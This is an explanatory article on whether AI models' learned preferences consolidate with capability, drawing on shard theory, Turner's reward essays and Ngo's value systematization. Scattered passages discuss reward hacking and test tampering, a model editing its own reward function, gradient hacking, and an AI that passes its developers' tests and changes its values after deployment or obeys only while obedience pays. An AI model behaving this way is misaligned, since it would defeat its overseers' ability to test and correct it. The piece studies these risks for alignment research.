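# How learned preferences are predicted to change as AI models become more capable

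## What does it mean for a model's preferences to consolidate?

A model's preferences consolidate when separate preferences come under a few broad ones that apply almost everywhere. These preferences are dispositions, learned in training, to choose some things over others, such as to answer briefly rather than at length, or to accept one request and refuse another. Researchers disagree about how they change as models become more capable. Some expect them to consolidate as models grow and train longer, leaving a smaller collection. Others expect each preference to keep influencing choices mainly in the kind of situation where it formed, so that even a very capable model has a large, loosely connected collection of them.

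The disagreement matters for predicting what a model will do in situations its developers never tested, because a few broad preferences, once known, would be a much better guide than a collection of narrow ones. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) reported that larger language models state more coherent preferences than smaller ones. Whether this is evidence of consolidation depends on what "coherent", "preference" and "larger" mean.

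### Policies, reward and the stages of training

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in a given situation. For a chess program, the situation is the board and the actions are the legal moves. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text or, over a longer stretch, a whole answer or a command to other software. The model's weights, the adjustable numbers in its neural network, determine its policy, so training changes the policy by changing the weights.

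Reward is a number that scores what the model has just done. It may come from people who rate answers or from a program that checks whether code passes its tests. After a high reward, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the same action more likely in that situation. The action also becomes more likely in similar situations, because the network processes similar inputs in similar ways. A low reward has the reverse effect. This procedure doesn't require the model to represent reward or aim at it. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme of that name, describes reward as strengthening the computations that ran shortly before it, so that they are more likely to run when the same cues return.

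Reward alone is too sparse to make a randomly initialised network competent in a complex environment, as *Shard Theory* notes. Developers of language models therefore begin with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The result is a base model, which can continue a terse engineer's forum post or a patient doctor's letter but has no settled tendency to behave like either writer. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually includes imitation of sample answers, and often reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and a second model, trained on those comparisons, supplies the reward. A preference in the finished assistant may come from either stage or both.

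### Two narrow preferences or one broad one

A model's learned preferences are what it tends to choose, whether or not it feels anything. Some economists use the word in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts their "revealed preference" view, that preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose, with the view most philosophers favour, that a preference is a judgment that explains the choice. The dispositional view suits AI models because anyone can observe what they choose, but quite different dispositions can produce the same observed choices.

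Suppose that during an assistant's post-training, programmers gave high ratings to short answers with working code, while people asking about symptoms and medicines gave high ratings to answers that covered causes, risks and when to see a doctor. The assistant might develop two context-bound preferences, meaning learned preferences that influence choice only in situations like those in which training rewarded them. An error message or a function name in the question would make it tend towards a brief answer, and medical vocabulary would make it tend towards a thorough one, without either preference affecting the other.

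One broader preference, for whatever helps the user, could produce the same behaviour as separate preferences for brief coding answers and thorough medical ones. A working programmer usually wants the code and little else, and a worried patient usually needs the whole picture. An assistant with the broader preference and one with the separate preferences would be indistinguishable on questions like those from training, but would behave differently on other kinds of questions.

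| Situation | Two context-bound preferences | One preference for what helps this user |
|---|---|---|
| A working programmer wants a sorting function | Brief | Brief |
| A patient asks whether two medicines interact | Thorough | Thorough |
| A beginner asks why a loop never ends | Brief | Thorough |
| A nurse in an emergency asks for a dose | Thorough | Brief |
| A tenant asks about a clause in a lease | No clear prediction | Depends on what the tenant needs |

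If further training moved the assistant from the middle column to the right-hand one, its preferences would have consolidated. The change could be partial, with a single preference coming to cover all technical subjects but not medicine. The older tendencies might also remain as special cases of the new one, a possibility the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization. The new preference might not be for helpfulness, since a preference for whatever earns a high rating, or for whatever an expert in the field would write, fits the first two rows of the table equally well.

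### Coherence

Coherence is the degree to which one ranking can describe a set of choices. Decision theorists split it into two conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity requires that if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then it ranks C at least as high as A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferences over a finite set of options meet both conditions exactly when a utility function can represent them. Such a function assigns each option X a number u(X), so that u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when the agent ranks B at least as high as A.

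These numbers show only the order of preferences, so 1, 2 and 3 represent the same preferences as 1, 50 and 51. We need to know how an agent chooses among gambles to make the distances between the numbers meaningful. Suppose an agent values gambles by their average utility and is indifferent between B and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of C and a one-quarter chance of A. Then B's utility is three quarters of the way from A's to C's.

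If preferences are dispositions to choose, completeness is easy to satisfy, since an assistant that must reply "A" or "B" always picks one. But transitivity can fail. Suppose that, for the same question, the assistant picks a short answer over a medium one, a medium one over a long one, and a long one over a short one. No utility function can represent this preference cycle, because it would need u(short) > u(medium) > u(long) > u(short). The usual argument against cycles is that they are costly. In Ngo's example, a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco, ending up back at the start and $150 poorer.

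Preferences can form a cycle when different considerations govern different comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer who compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty, and who may then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. However, the absence of cycles does not show that a single standard governs every choice.

### Why coherence is not consolidation

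Whether the assistant with two context-bound preferences counts as coherent depends on how its outcomes are defined. If the only outcomes are "brief answer" and "thorough answer", no utility function fits its choices, because its coding choices require u(brief) > u(thorough) and its medical choices require the opposite. If the outcomes include the context, there are four: brief on code, thorough on code, brief on medicine, and thorough on medicine. When "brief on code" and "thorough on medicine" are given the value 1 and the others 0, the assistant always picks the highest-valued outcome available, so it counts as perfectly coherent even though nothing about it has changed.

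The trick works for any pattern of choice whatever. Let c(s) be the option that a policy picks in situation s, and define

U(s, a) = 1 if a = c(s), and 0 otherwise.

Every choice the policy makes then maximises U. Even the cycle among short, medium and long answers disappears if the description of each outcome includes the alternative the assistant turned down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a standing worry about the whole theory, because if redescribing outcomes can make any set of preferences fit, the theory cannot rule any out as irrational. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about histories, crediting the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Any course of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that exact history above all others.

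*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) examines whether a stricter rule about outcomes could block the trick. If outcomes are whole histories of the world, the circular traveller is consistent because he simply likes going round in circles. Ngo therefore considered counting only momentary states of the world as outcomes, which seems to make the traveller inconsistent. But the traveller is older and has new memories when he gets back to San Francisco, so the state is a new one. The rule also excludes sensible aims, such as writing a book that somebody will read every year for a thousand years, because success can't be judged from any single moment. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behaviour. He later added a note saying that he had lost confidence in the usefulness of his two definitions but still stood by the general argument.

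People still call each other inconsistent because they ignore differences that seem not to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records one reply that justifies this by limiting which descriptions of outcomes are admissible, for instance by trading off how well a description fits the agent's choices against how simple it is. For learned preferences, simplicity is the limit that matters. A utility function with a separate entry for every context grows with each context added, and it gives no prediction about the tenant's lease until somebody has watched the assistant answer a question about leases. "What helps this user" is short and does give a prediction. Consolidation is therefore the claim that a short description, fixed in advance, predicts choices across many contexts, including new ones. A stronger version adds that the computations inside the model share this structure,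 which behaviour can support but not prove.

Context still matters after preferences consolidate. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) distinguishes two ways in which choices can depend on context. The properties that motivate the chooser may vary from one context to the next, or they may include properties that themselves refer to the context. The assistant with two narrow preferences fits the first description, since it favours short answers about code and thorough answers about medicine. After consolidation, it is motivated in both cases by whether an answer helps this user, which depends on who the user is.

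The distinction also limits what arguments for coherence can establish. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, has argued that strong enough optimisation should remove plainly wasteful violations of coherence. Even if he is right, an assistant that is brief about code and thorough about medicine wastes nothing, and nobody can drain money from it by switching topics, so removing waste would not require its two preferences to merge. Conversely, an assistant with a single broad preference may still choose incoherently if it makes different mistakes on different occasions about what would help.

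### Three kinds of consistency

Experimenters can test for consistency by asking a model a fixed set of questions, usually several times, and checking whether one ranking fits the answers. Mazeika and colleagues did this by describing two outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic coffee mug and receiving $5,000, and asking which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and fitted a utility model, which gives each outcome a number, to the resulting choice frequencies. A good fit shows a stable ranking within the single context of answering survey questions. An assistant with thousands of context-bound preferences could produce such a fit if the survey activates the same few each time.

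A more demanding test changes the wording or language of the questions, or the conversation that comes before them. It bears more directly on consolidation, but researchers must decide which changes should affect the answer. The answer should stay the same when two options switch order, but it should change when a patient replaces a programmer, at least for the assistant in the example. Simply counting changed answers would miss this difference.

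A model can state consistent preferences and still not act on them. An assistant might say in a survey that it prefers to answer coding questions briefly, then write three pages when a user asks for a function. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which they obtain by asking, from revealed preferences, which they infer from choices. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences.

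### What "more capable" means

A model can be more capable because it has more weights or because it trained for longer, on more text in pretraining or through more rounds of reward in post-training. It can also be more capable without any change to its weights if it has more time to reason, writing out intermediate steps before it answers.

Extra time to reason after training cannot by itself consolidate learned preferences, because it doesn't change the model's weights. It can still change which preferences influence a choice. With more time, the assistant may work out that the person with the endless loop is a beginner, and explain. Longer training does change the weights, but more rounds of reward on the same coding questions may have quite different effects from the same number spread over many subjects. Benchmark scores don't separate these effects. Mazeika and colleagues plotted the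 coherence of models' stated preferences against accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. A model can score well on such an exam because it is large or because it trained for a long time, so a correlation with the score doesn't show which of these, if either, made the preferences more coherent.

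## Why might reward produce preferences tied to context?

Each reward changes a network based only on what it did in one situation, so an assistant rewarded for brief coding answers and thorough medical answers can end up with two separate preferences. How far each preference spreads to other situations depends on how much of the network the situations share. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, argues that reward strengthens computations in the contexts where they occur and is not itself the trained model's aim.

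### Reward as a cause, not a goal

Turner argued against the assumption that a model trained with reward will pursue reward once it is clever enough. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, it would give up pizza to get the reward that normally follows eating it. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally. It relies on an unusual choice because the task and the reward come together in ordinary training, so agents pursuing either one behave the same way.

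In Turner's main example, a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, and each press updates the agent's network. The network is processing the trash and the can while the agent works, so the update strengthens computations such as "if there is trash near the centre of view, grab it". If the agent later learns that the button causes these updates, that knowledge alone gives it no motive to press the button, because its choices still come from computations about trash. Turner allowed that reward can become a goal. If an agent already chose actions because it expected reward, reward would strengthen that habit too. He expected generally intelligent agents to value reward as a secondary matter.

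He also argued that reward is not a utility function. A utility function ranks outcomes, whereas a reward determines how much the network changes after an outcome. Developers often give small rewards for intermediate steps, such as approaching the can, although nobody values that step for its own sake.

In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. These methods adjust the policy directly from the actions it tried and the rewards that followed, without a separate model that predicts consequences and searches for the plan with the highest reward. A program built around such a search would pursue reward by design, as Turner accepted of AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward. The essay still covers much of the reinforcement learning that developers use on language models. But the restriction concerns only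 the training algorithm. A policy-gradient method could train a network that learns to plan internally, and we can't tell from the algorithm alone what that planning would aim at.

### What one update changes

In REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, the change in the weights after one action is

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, s for the situation, a for the action the model took, and π(a | s) for the probability the policy gave that action. R is the reward, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), has one entry for each weight, which measures how fast the logarithm of that probability rises as the weight increases. If a weight had no influence on the probability of that action in that situation, its entry is zero and the update doesn't change that weight. In practice, developers usually replace R with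 the reward minus the expected reward, so that an action that earns less than expected becomes less likely.

The update formula ties learning to context because it contains only the situation that arose and the action the model took. Within the network, the gradient for a weight connecting two units is proportional to the activity of the unit sending the signal. If a unit that responds to medical vocabulary is inactive while the assistant answers a coding question, the update from that answer leaves the unit's outgoing weights unchanged.

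"Strengthens" is a slight simplification, because an update can also create a tendency that did not exist before, as in the next example, where the weights start at zero. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that preceded it, but corrected this in November 2022 to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

### Two contexts and a shared weight

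Suppose an assistant chooses between A, a brief answer, and B, a thorough one. Context 1 is a question about code and context 2 a question about medicine. Let the chance of A in context c be

P(A | c) = σ(w + v_c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The weight w affects both contexts, while v₁ affects only code and v₂ only medicine. All three start at 0, so the chance of a brief answer is 0.50 in both contexts. The assistant then gives a brief coding answer and receives a reward of 1. The gradient of log σ(w + v₁) is 1 − σ(w + v₁) = 0.5 for both w and v₁, and 0 for v₂. With a learning rate of 1, the update raises w and v₁ to 0.5 each. The chance of a brief answer becomes σ(1) = 0.73 for code and σ(0.5) = 0.62 for medicine, although the assistant has not been trained on any medical questions. Without the shared weight, the chance for medicine would have stayed at 0.50.

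Suppose users reward thorough answers about medicine. When the assistant gives one, the gradient is −σ(w + v₂) = −0.62 for both the shared weight w and v₂, so the update moves w back down. The table continues these updates, alternating between the two contexts.

| Latest rewarded choice | w | v₁ | v₂ | Chance of brief, code | Chance of brief, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
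| Brief on code | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Thorough on medicine | −0.12 | 0.50 | −0.62 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Brief on code | 0.28 | 0.91 | −0.62 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Thorough on medicine | −0.13 | 0.91 | −1.04 | 0.68 | 0.24 |

The two contexts push the shared weight in opposite directions, so it stays near zero, while the specific weights move steadily apart. The assistant therefore learns a separate preference for each context. A question about a lease has no trained weight of its own, so the chance of a brief answer is σ(w), or 0.47 after the last row. This is close to even, so the assistant has learned almost no preference about the length of its answers to such questions.

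The same rule can also produce a broad preference. If users had rewarded a brief answer once in each context, w would have reached 0.88, and the chance of a brief answer about the lease would have been 0.71. Along with reinforcement, how far a preference spreads depends on which weights the contexts share and whether their rewards agree.

For a choice between two actions, a small update in situation s changes the score behind the choice in another situation, s′, by approximately

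α × R × (1 − p) × K(s, s′),

where p is the chance the policy gave to the rewarded action, the score is the quantity inside σ, and K measures how far the two scores depend on the same weights. In the example, K is 2 within a context and 1 between contexts, which is why the first reward raised the score by 1 for code and 0.5 for medicine. Researchers call K the neural tangent kernel. Turner cited it in a footnote to support his view that networks learn most easily along the lines of concepts they already have. Someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals in general.

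Whether two contexts push a shared weight in the same direction also depends on the concepts the network has. Rewarding brief coding answers and thorough medical ones pushes the weight in opposite directions if it represents brevity, but in the same direction if it represents giving whichever answer will earn a high rating. Turner acknowledged that, with a broad range of tasks, solving mazes and writing sonnets might both reinforce computations about reward, while each task reinforces its own specialised computations only narrowly. He added that training would favour other motives for doing the rewarded activities just as strongly.

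### From reinforced computations to shards

Turner and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, built a theory of human values on this mechanism. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as "shards", influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. For example, seeing a friend smile triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Reinforcement like this forms a shard, a preference for similar choices in similar circumstances.

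Shards can grow without merging. *Shard Theory*, by David Udell with feedback from Pope and Turner, describes a baby whose first taste of a lollipop strengthens a tendency to reach for bright red disks. If crying later brings a lollipop within sight, the baby reaches for it, and the next taste strengthens both the crying and the reaching. Long chains of such tendencies respond to more cues and draw on more knowledge than the original reflex. These chains may share the parts of the network that recognise objects, as the two contexts above share w, or each may have its own.

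Udell modelled the larger shards as negotiators. In one of his examples, a student turns down a top law school because she expects that life there would strengthen an egoistic streak she dislikes. The negotiation is a metaphor: several preferences influence her choice at once, and she can predict how it would change her later preferences. When preferences combine badly, behaviour may alternate, as in a person who avoids bars for weeks and then drinks heavily when a drink is within reach. Udell argued that if they combined perfectly, behaviour would resemble maximising one blended utility function. Shard theory therefore doesn't predict that a capable agent must be incoherent.

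He similarly explained moral reflection as a search for one rule that satisfies every shard in the situations where that shard is active. The shards don't determine how the rule applies outside those situations, so reflection could produce a single broad rule that an observer could not have predicted.

Turner argued that reflection would also protect existing preferences. If the trash-collecting agent can foresee that pressing its reward button would make it care about the button and put away less trash, it leaves the button alone. Pope added that the agent might still want control of the button, to prevent changes it wouldn't endorse. But this protection works only if the agent can predict its own updates and avoid the experiences that would cause them. Daniel Filan, commenting on a version in which an honest agent avoids learning to trick people, doubted that it would avoid such experiences.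 Complex environments reward trying new things in case they turn out well, and he thought this could push an agent towards manipulation.

These claims about bargaining and reflection go well beyond the update formula, which doesn't show that training will produce shards that can plan or foresee their own development. Udell himself thought shard theory would probably not work out, and he had no good explanation for how people get better at learning from mistakes as they age. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* (2024) compared the theory with research on learning. It found that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but that the theory neglects top-down influences that may make value learning less local. For instance, someone persuaded by an argument against eating meat may order differently in every restaurant without having been rewarded for doing so. In a later comment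 on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner said he was less committed to predicting which shards would form, because he expected the most influential AI systems to be language models with tools and supporting software rather than networks with goals of their own.

### Would stronger training select for the pursuit of reward?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target* that training probably would produce models that pursue reward. Once a model understands the world well, doing whatever it expects to earn reward should outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour pursuing reward. For example, if raters are impressed by confident mistakes, an assistant that pursues ratings will make them and score higher than one that tries to help.

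Turner replied in the essay that selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies it. If an agent receives reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object present, training favours reaching red objects as much as reaching the goal. He added that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who pursue genetic fitness as such.

Christiano objected that this works only if reward and task completion match perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden similarly argued that an AI trained on human feedback could almost always score slightly higher by working out which action would earn the highest rating. Steven Byrnes answered that other pressures in training might still favour a policy that scores slightly lower. A perfect match looks hard to achieve for language models, since raters make mistakes and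 no rating captures exactly what helps a user. But training can reinforce a higher-scoring behaviour only if the model sometimes produces it.

Pope relied on that limit in his reply to a story from another commenter, Wei Dai. Dai imagined an agent that can observe its own reward and wonders whether trying to increase it would be good. He suggested that even if the agent answers "bad", a small change towards "good" would raise expected reward, so the training algorithm would make that change. Pope replied that the algorithm can't do this if the agent never explores the answer "good", because no gradient then points towards it.

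The arithmetic of the two-action example supports Pope, with a qualification. If A has probability p and earns reward r_A, while B earns r_B, the expected gradient on the score is

p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B).

When p = 0, this is zero no matter how large A's advantage is. When p is one in a million, it is positive, but A will occur on average only once in a million attempts. In the model above, one reward of 1 for A would then raise its probability to only about seven in a million, but a reward of 10 would raise it to more than 99%. An agent could therefore learn to pursue a very large reward after getting it once by accident, unless the algorithm limits the size of each update, as PPO is designed to do.

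Oliver Sourbut pointed out another exception: reinforcement can make an untried action more likely when the network generalises from actions it has tried. In our example, a brief answer to the medical question became more likely before the assistant had answered any medical questions. If rewards in many contexts strengthen a shared tendency to look for what earns a high rating, that tendency could influence choices in situations the model has never explored. The protection Pope's reply gives therefore depends on the same shared weights that determine whether narrow preferences spread.

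Pretraining weakens the reply further. In 2022, Turner thought that an agent's early computations would concern the task, because an agent starting from scratch would not yet know about reward. He withdrew that argument for language models in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (Turner, 2025), because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Training may therefore strengthen thoughts about reward that are already present. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did, but still predicts that reinforcement learning will not produce them spontaneously. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

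Language models often cheat, for instance by writing a program that just returns the answers its tests expect. Turner calls this specification gaming, because the model satisfies the task in an unintended way and need not care about the reward signal. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) likewise distinguishes training that reinforces bad behaviour through a flawed reward from models cheating on a task given in a prompt. A commenter on Turner's 2025 post suggested a motive between the two extremes: models such as OpenAI's o3 weakly "want" to solve the task, sometimes by tampering with its tests, but probably only in certain coding contexts. Such a preference would be broader than any particular trick that earned reward, but still tied to context.

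### Was the argument new?

Chris van Merwijk objected that the essay's basic point was already in "Risks from Learned Optimization", his 2019 paper with Evan Hubinger and others. The paper distinguishes the base objective, which training uses to score a model, from any objective the trained model itself pursues. Hubinger said the paper stated explicitly that nobody knew how to train an agent to optimise a specified reward. Turner answered that the paper still called reward an "objective" and reasoned mostly about what training selects and too little about which computations an update changes. Van Merwijk considered this a difference of wording, because the paper's account of deceptive models already depended on reward reinforcing existing computations in the network.

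Turner later accepted that at least some researchers had understood the point before him. Both sides of this dispute over priority accepted the mechanism, and they differed more over what they expected it to produce. The 2019 paper was mainly about trained models that search for ways to achieve an objective of their own, while Pope and Turner described many influences that context switches on and off. The update formula permits either result, so predicting consolidation requires further assumptions about networks and their training.

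## Why might separate preferences merge into broader ones?

The prediction that separate preferences will merge depends on training, or the model itself, favouring a broad preference over several narrow ones. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) gives the fullest account of why this might happen. Ngo argued that agents tend to move towards simple values that apply widely, and that this tendency competes with another, to keep the values they already have.

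### Simplicity and conservatism

Value systematization happens when an agent learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Ngo uses "values" to mean concepts that the agent treats as desirable for their own sake, although he doubts that anyone can separate these cleanly from means to other ends. His definition therefore covers how a model represents its values as well as what it chooses. An assistant that had systematized its preferences would answer coding questions briefly because brevity helps programmers, and would stop being brief if it learned that brevity didn't help them.

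Ngo based the idea on how beliefs change. Physicists, for example, came to treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. When a commenter doubted that general relativity is the simpler theory, Ngo replied that it is simpler than Newtonian mechanics plus an ad hoc adjustment for Mercury's orbit. He admitted that this sense of "simpler" is hard to define precisely, and wondered whether the real aim is to derive everything from a small set of premises.

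In Ngo's account, an agent's existing values and goals constrain new values much as data constrain a new theory. He calls the pressure to preserve them conservatism. In his main example, utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mostly about maximising welfare. This gives them clear answers in cases where their intuitions gave none, but it also overrides some of those intuitions. Someone who turns many separate worries about damage to nature into an identity as an environmentalist gives up much less. Ngo's account explains why preferences might merge but doesn't predict how far they would. He wrote that finding the correct amount of systematization, if there is one, would take a theory of cognition and morality that nobody has yet.

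### How training could merge preferences

Networks trained by gradient descent tend towards simple solutions. Developers usually strengthen this bias with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Ngo compared value systematization to grokking, in which a network that has already learned its training examples generalises much better after further training.

The two-context example can show how weight decay might merge preferences that formed separately. Let w now be the strength of a shared preference for whichever answer helps the user, while v₁ favours brief answers about code and v₂ favours thorough answers about medicine. The chance of the rewarded kind of answer is σ(w + v₁) for code, σ(w + v₂) for medicine and σ(w) for a question about a lease. Suppose that continued reward holds both w + v₁ and w + v₂ at 3. Many combinations of weights satisfy this condition,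 including these three:

| Preferences | w | v₁ | v₂ | Sum of squared weights | Chance, code and medicine | Chance, lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate only | 0 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Shared only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mostly shared | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Weight decay favours the combination with the smallest sum of squares, which is the last row. It shrinks all three weights, but rewards in both contexts rebuild w, while rewards in only one context rebuild each of v₁ and v₂. With n contexts, the shared weight settles at 3n/(n + 1) and each separate weight at 3/(n + 1). For ten contexts, these are 2.73 and 0.27, so the separate preferences nearly vanish. The assistant's answers about code and medicine stay the same throughout, so the change shows up only when the assistant is asked a new kind of question.

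The example assumes that the network already has a concept of what helps a user, and it doesn't count the complexity of that concept. Ngo likewise argued that a value is simple only relative to the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world. He noted that it would be odd to value doing what God wants without believing in any god. He also noted that a simple value may require complicated strategies, as utilitarianism does, so merging values may not make the model as a whole simpler, and he left that problem open.

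Several factors favor conservatism, the tendency of a model to keep its existing values. Gradient descent moves the weights in small steps, so a network's representations of its values change slowly by default. The training signal can also weaken before it reaches the network's early layers, which would protect any values stored there. Developers who want stable models may also take steps such as lowering the learning rate. But Ngo warned against measuring conservatism by how far the weights move, because an agent could keep most of its goals while some of them changed from ends into means.

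### Merging by reasoning

Ngo thought the model could also help merge its own goals. When two of them conflict in a new situation, it may reason about how to trade them off, and later training may "distil" the conclusion into its weights, so that it no longer needs to repeat the reasoning. A model could even work out which new values would best unify its current ones and try to get training to instil them, which would be a form of gradient hacking. A commenter asked whether this would require the model to understand its own network far better than people understand such networks today. Ngo thought it generally would, but not always. For example, he wrote that if he decided to think about strawberries all day, his values would probably end up more related to strawberries.

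The two routes differ in timing. Weight decay acts throughout ordinary training, whether or not any preferences conflict. An AI has little need to reason about its values until they conflict or fail to give an answer, which happens mostly in unfamiliar situations. Ngo therefore suggested that novel inputs might trigger systematization. He compared this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. An AI could similarly pass its developers' tests with its preferences still separate, then merge them after deployment. But the merger would become a lasting disposition only if later training incorporated it into the model.

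Another commenter accepted the account for training but not for self-reflection. He argued that an AI that suddenly gained the ability to modify itself might change its values for idiosyncratic reasons, without the guardrails that people have.

### From obedience to high reward

In one of Ngo's examples, obedience and appearing trustworthy merge into "getting high reward". Suppose an assistant acquires a preference for each because users rate it highly for doing what they ask and for sounding reliable, sometimes even when it is confidently wrong. If it also learns that it is a model in training and that ratings shape its weights, it gains a single concept, earning high ratings, that covers both. Adopting high reward as its value would barely change its behaviour in training. But it would then obey only as a means to high reward, and would disobey whenever it expected disobedience to earn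 a higher rating.

This route partly avoids Pope's objection that training can't reinforce a choice the model never tries. The merger doesn't require new behaviour, because it changes the motive for behaviour that training already rewards. It does require that the model understands its training and that "high reward" is simpler for the model than the preferences it replaces.

Ngo was cautious about this example because high reward, though a simple aim during training, becomes ill-defined once training stops and nobody assigns rewards. He therefore expected further systematization to push the model towards values that make sense in more situations. Paul Christiano had suggested that an AI could instead care about the reward it would get if the current episode became training data. Ngo found this condition messy because the AI's actions might affect whether the episode is included, and because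 an AI with strong evidence that it was not in training would have to imagine a bizarre, improbable world to decide what to do.

The same starting values can merge in other ways. Ngo suggested that appearing trustworthy and developing emotional connections with people might merge into "gaining influence over humans". Obedience and human morality might instead merge into doing what the human would have wanted in some idealised setting, which he considered a helpful outcome. He thought it hard to predict which outcome an AI would reach, or to detect the change afterwards.

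### Why values might narrow instead

Simplicity can also favour a narrower value. Ngo calls this value concretization, and imagines an AI that values acquiring resources and then trains further in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing money earns as much reward there as valuing resources in general, so if valuing money is also simpler, the broad value may disappear. Ngo suggests that a network might lose the broad value by pruning circuits it no longer uses.

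Narrow training has a similar effect in the arithmetic above. If the mostly shared assistant then trains only on code, v₂ decays to zero, and w and v₁ settle at 1.5 each. The chance of the right kind of answer falls from 0.95 to 0.82 for medicine and from 0.88 to 0.82 for the lease. Training in many contexts therefore matters for both forming and keeping a broad preference.

The two processes can also work together. If all but one of an agent's values merge, the one left out accounts for a large share of the remaining complexity, and dropping it would simplify the agent considerably. Ngo also saw a possible benefit for safety. If an AI behaves well only to pursue a hidden aim later, and that aim rarely affects what it does, it may be simpler for the AI to value the good behaviour directly, and training could remove the hidden aim.

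### Shards that lose their influence

Ngo was broadly sympathetic to shard theory, but thought its supporters overlooked how one-sided the negotiation among shards could be. The negotiation might produce a coalition in which some shards have almost no power. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only as a means, and start lying whenever it is useful. He was therefore sceptical of using shards to argue that AI is very unlikely to be dangerous.

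Ngo's utilitarian doesn't fit Udell's picture of reflection as satisfying every active shard, because the honesty shard loses even in the situations that used to activate it. Shard theorists don't think a value has to hold everywhere to matter. *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* argues that the influences on an agent's decisions need not be "globally robust" or perfect.

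Ngo called his account very speculative. Most of his human examples come from morality, where he thinks people have the strongest urge to systematize, and he noted that hardly anyone feels the need to systematize their taste in food. He also suggested that AIs might systematize less than people do, because human brains have much tighter limits on size and data than artificial networks and so may depend more on simplicity to reach the same ability. If so, making a network larger could weaken one of the pressures towards merging.

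### Why would an agent give up its values?

Thane Ruthenis once held a view very similar to the one in *Value systematization*. His earlier model, *Value Formation*, described an agent developing from a bundle of heuristics into a single powerful optimiser. In the comments on *Value systematization*, he explained why he had thought training would encourage this. Once an agent can plan in general terms, training has to direct that planning at some goal, but the agent may have no concept of what training is selecting for. It does have many heuristics that each work in some context, so a drive to find the purpose behind them would serve as a substitute. He still found the story plausible, but no longer thought it necessary.

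Ruthenis objected that an agent that values X, Y and Z has no reason to rewrite itself to value some simpler W. If W generates only X, Y and Z, adopting it changes nothing, and if it leads to anything else, the agent's current values give it a reason not to adopt W. The agent might use W as a shortcut when it needs to plan quickly, but it would keep checking that W still served X, Y and Z.

He proposed that what looks like systematization is this kind of shortcut. An agent can describe the world in detail or in summary, and can translate its values from one level to the other. If u(l) is the value it gives to a detailed state l, the value of a summary h is

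u′(h) = E[u(l) | h],

the average of u over the detailed states that h leaves possible, weighted by their probability. An agent that cares only about two friends, Alice and Bob, might find that a healthy national economy is usually good for both and pursue economic growth in its large-scale plans. It would seem to care about everyone, but it would drop growth if growth harmed Alice and Bob. Ruthenis thought people do drift into caring about the summary itself, because they forget that it was only a means. An ideal agent would not forget.

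Ngo agreed that agents translate values in this way but argued that this does not always preserve the original values. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed with their theology, that organisms suited their environments, and evolutionary theory changed that idea rather than just summarising it. Ngo argued that values can be just as unclear. Someone with several moral rules may have no procedure for resolving conflicts between them and no settled view of what counts as a lie. Systematizing answers these questions, so an agent that wants its preferences to be well defined across many situations has a reason to do it.

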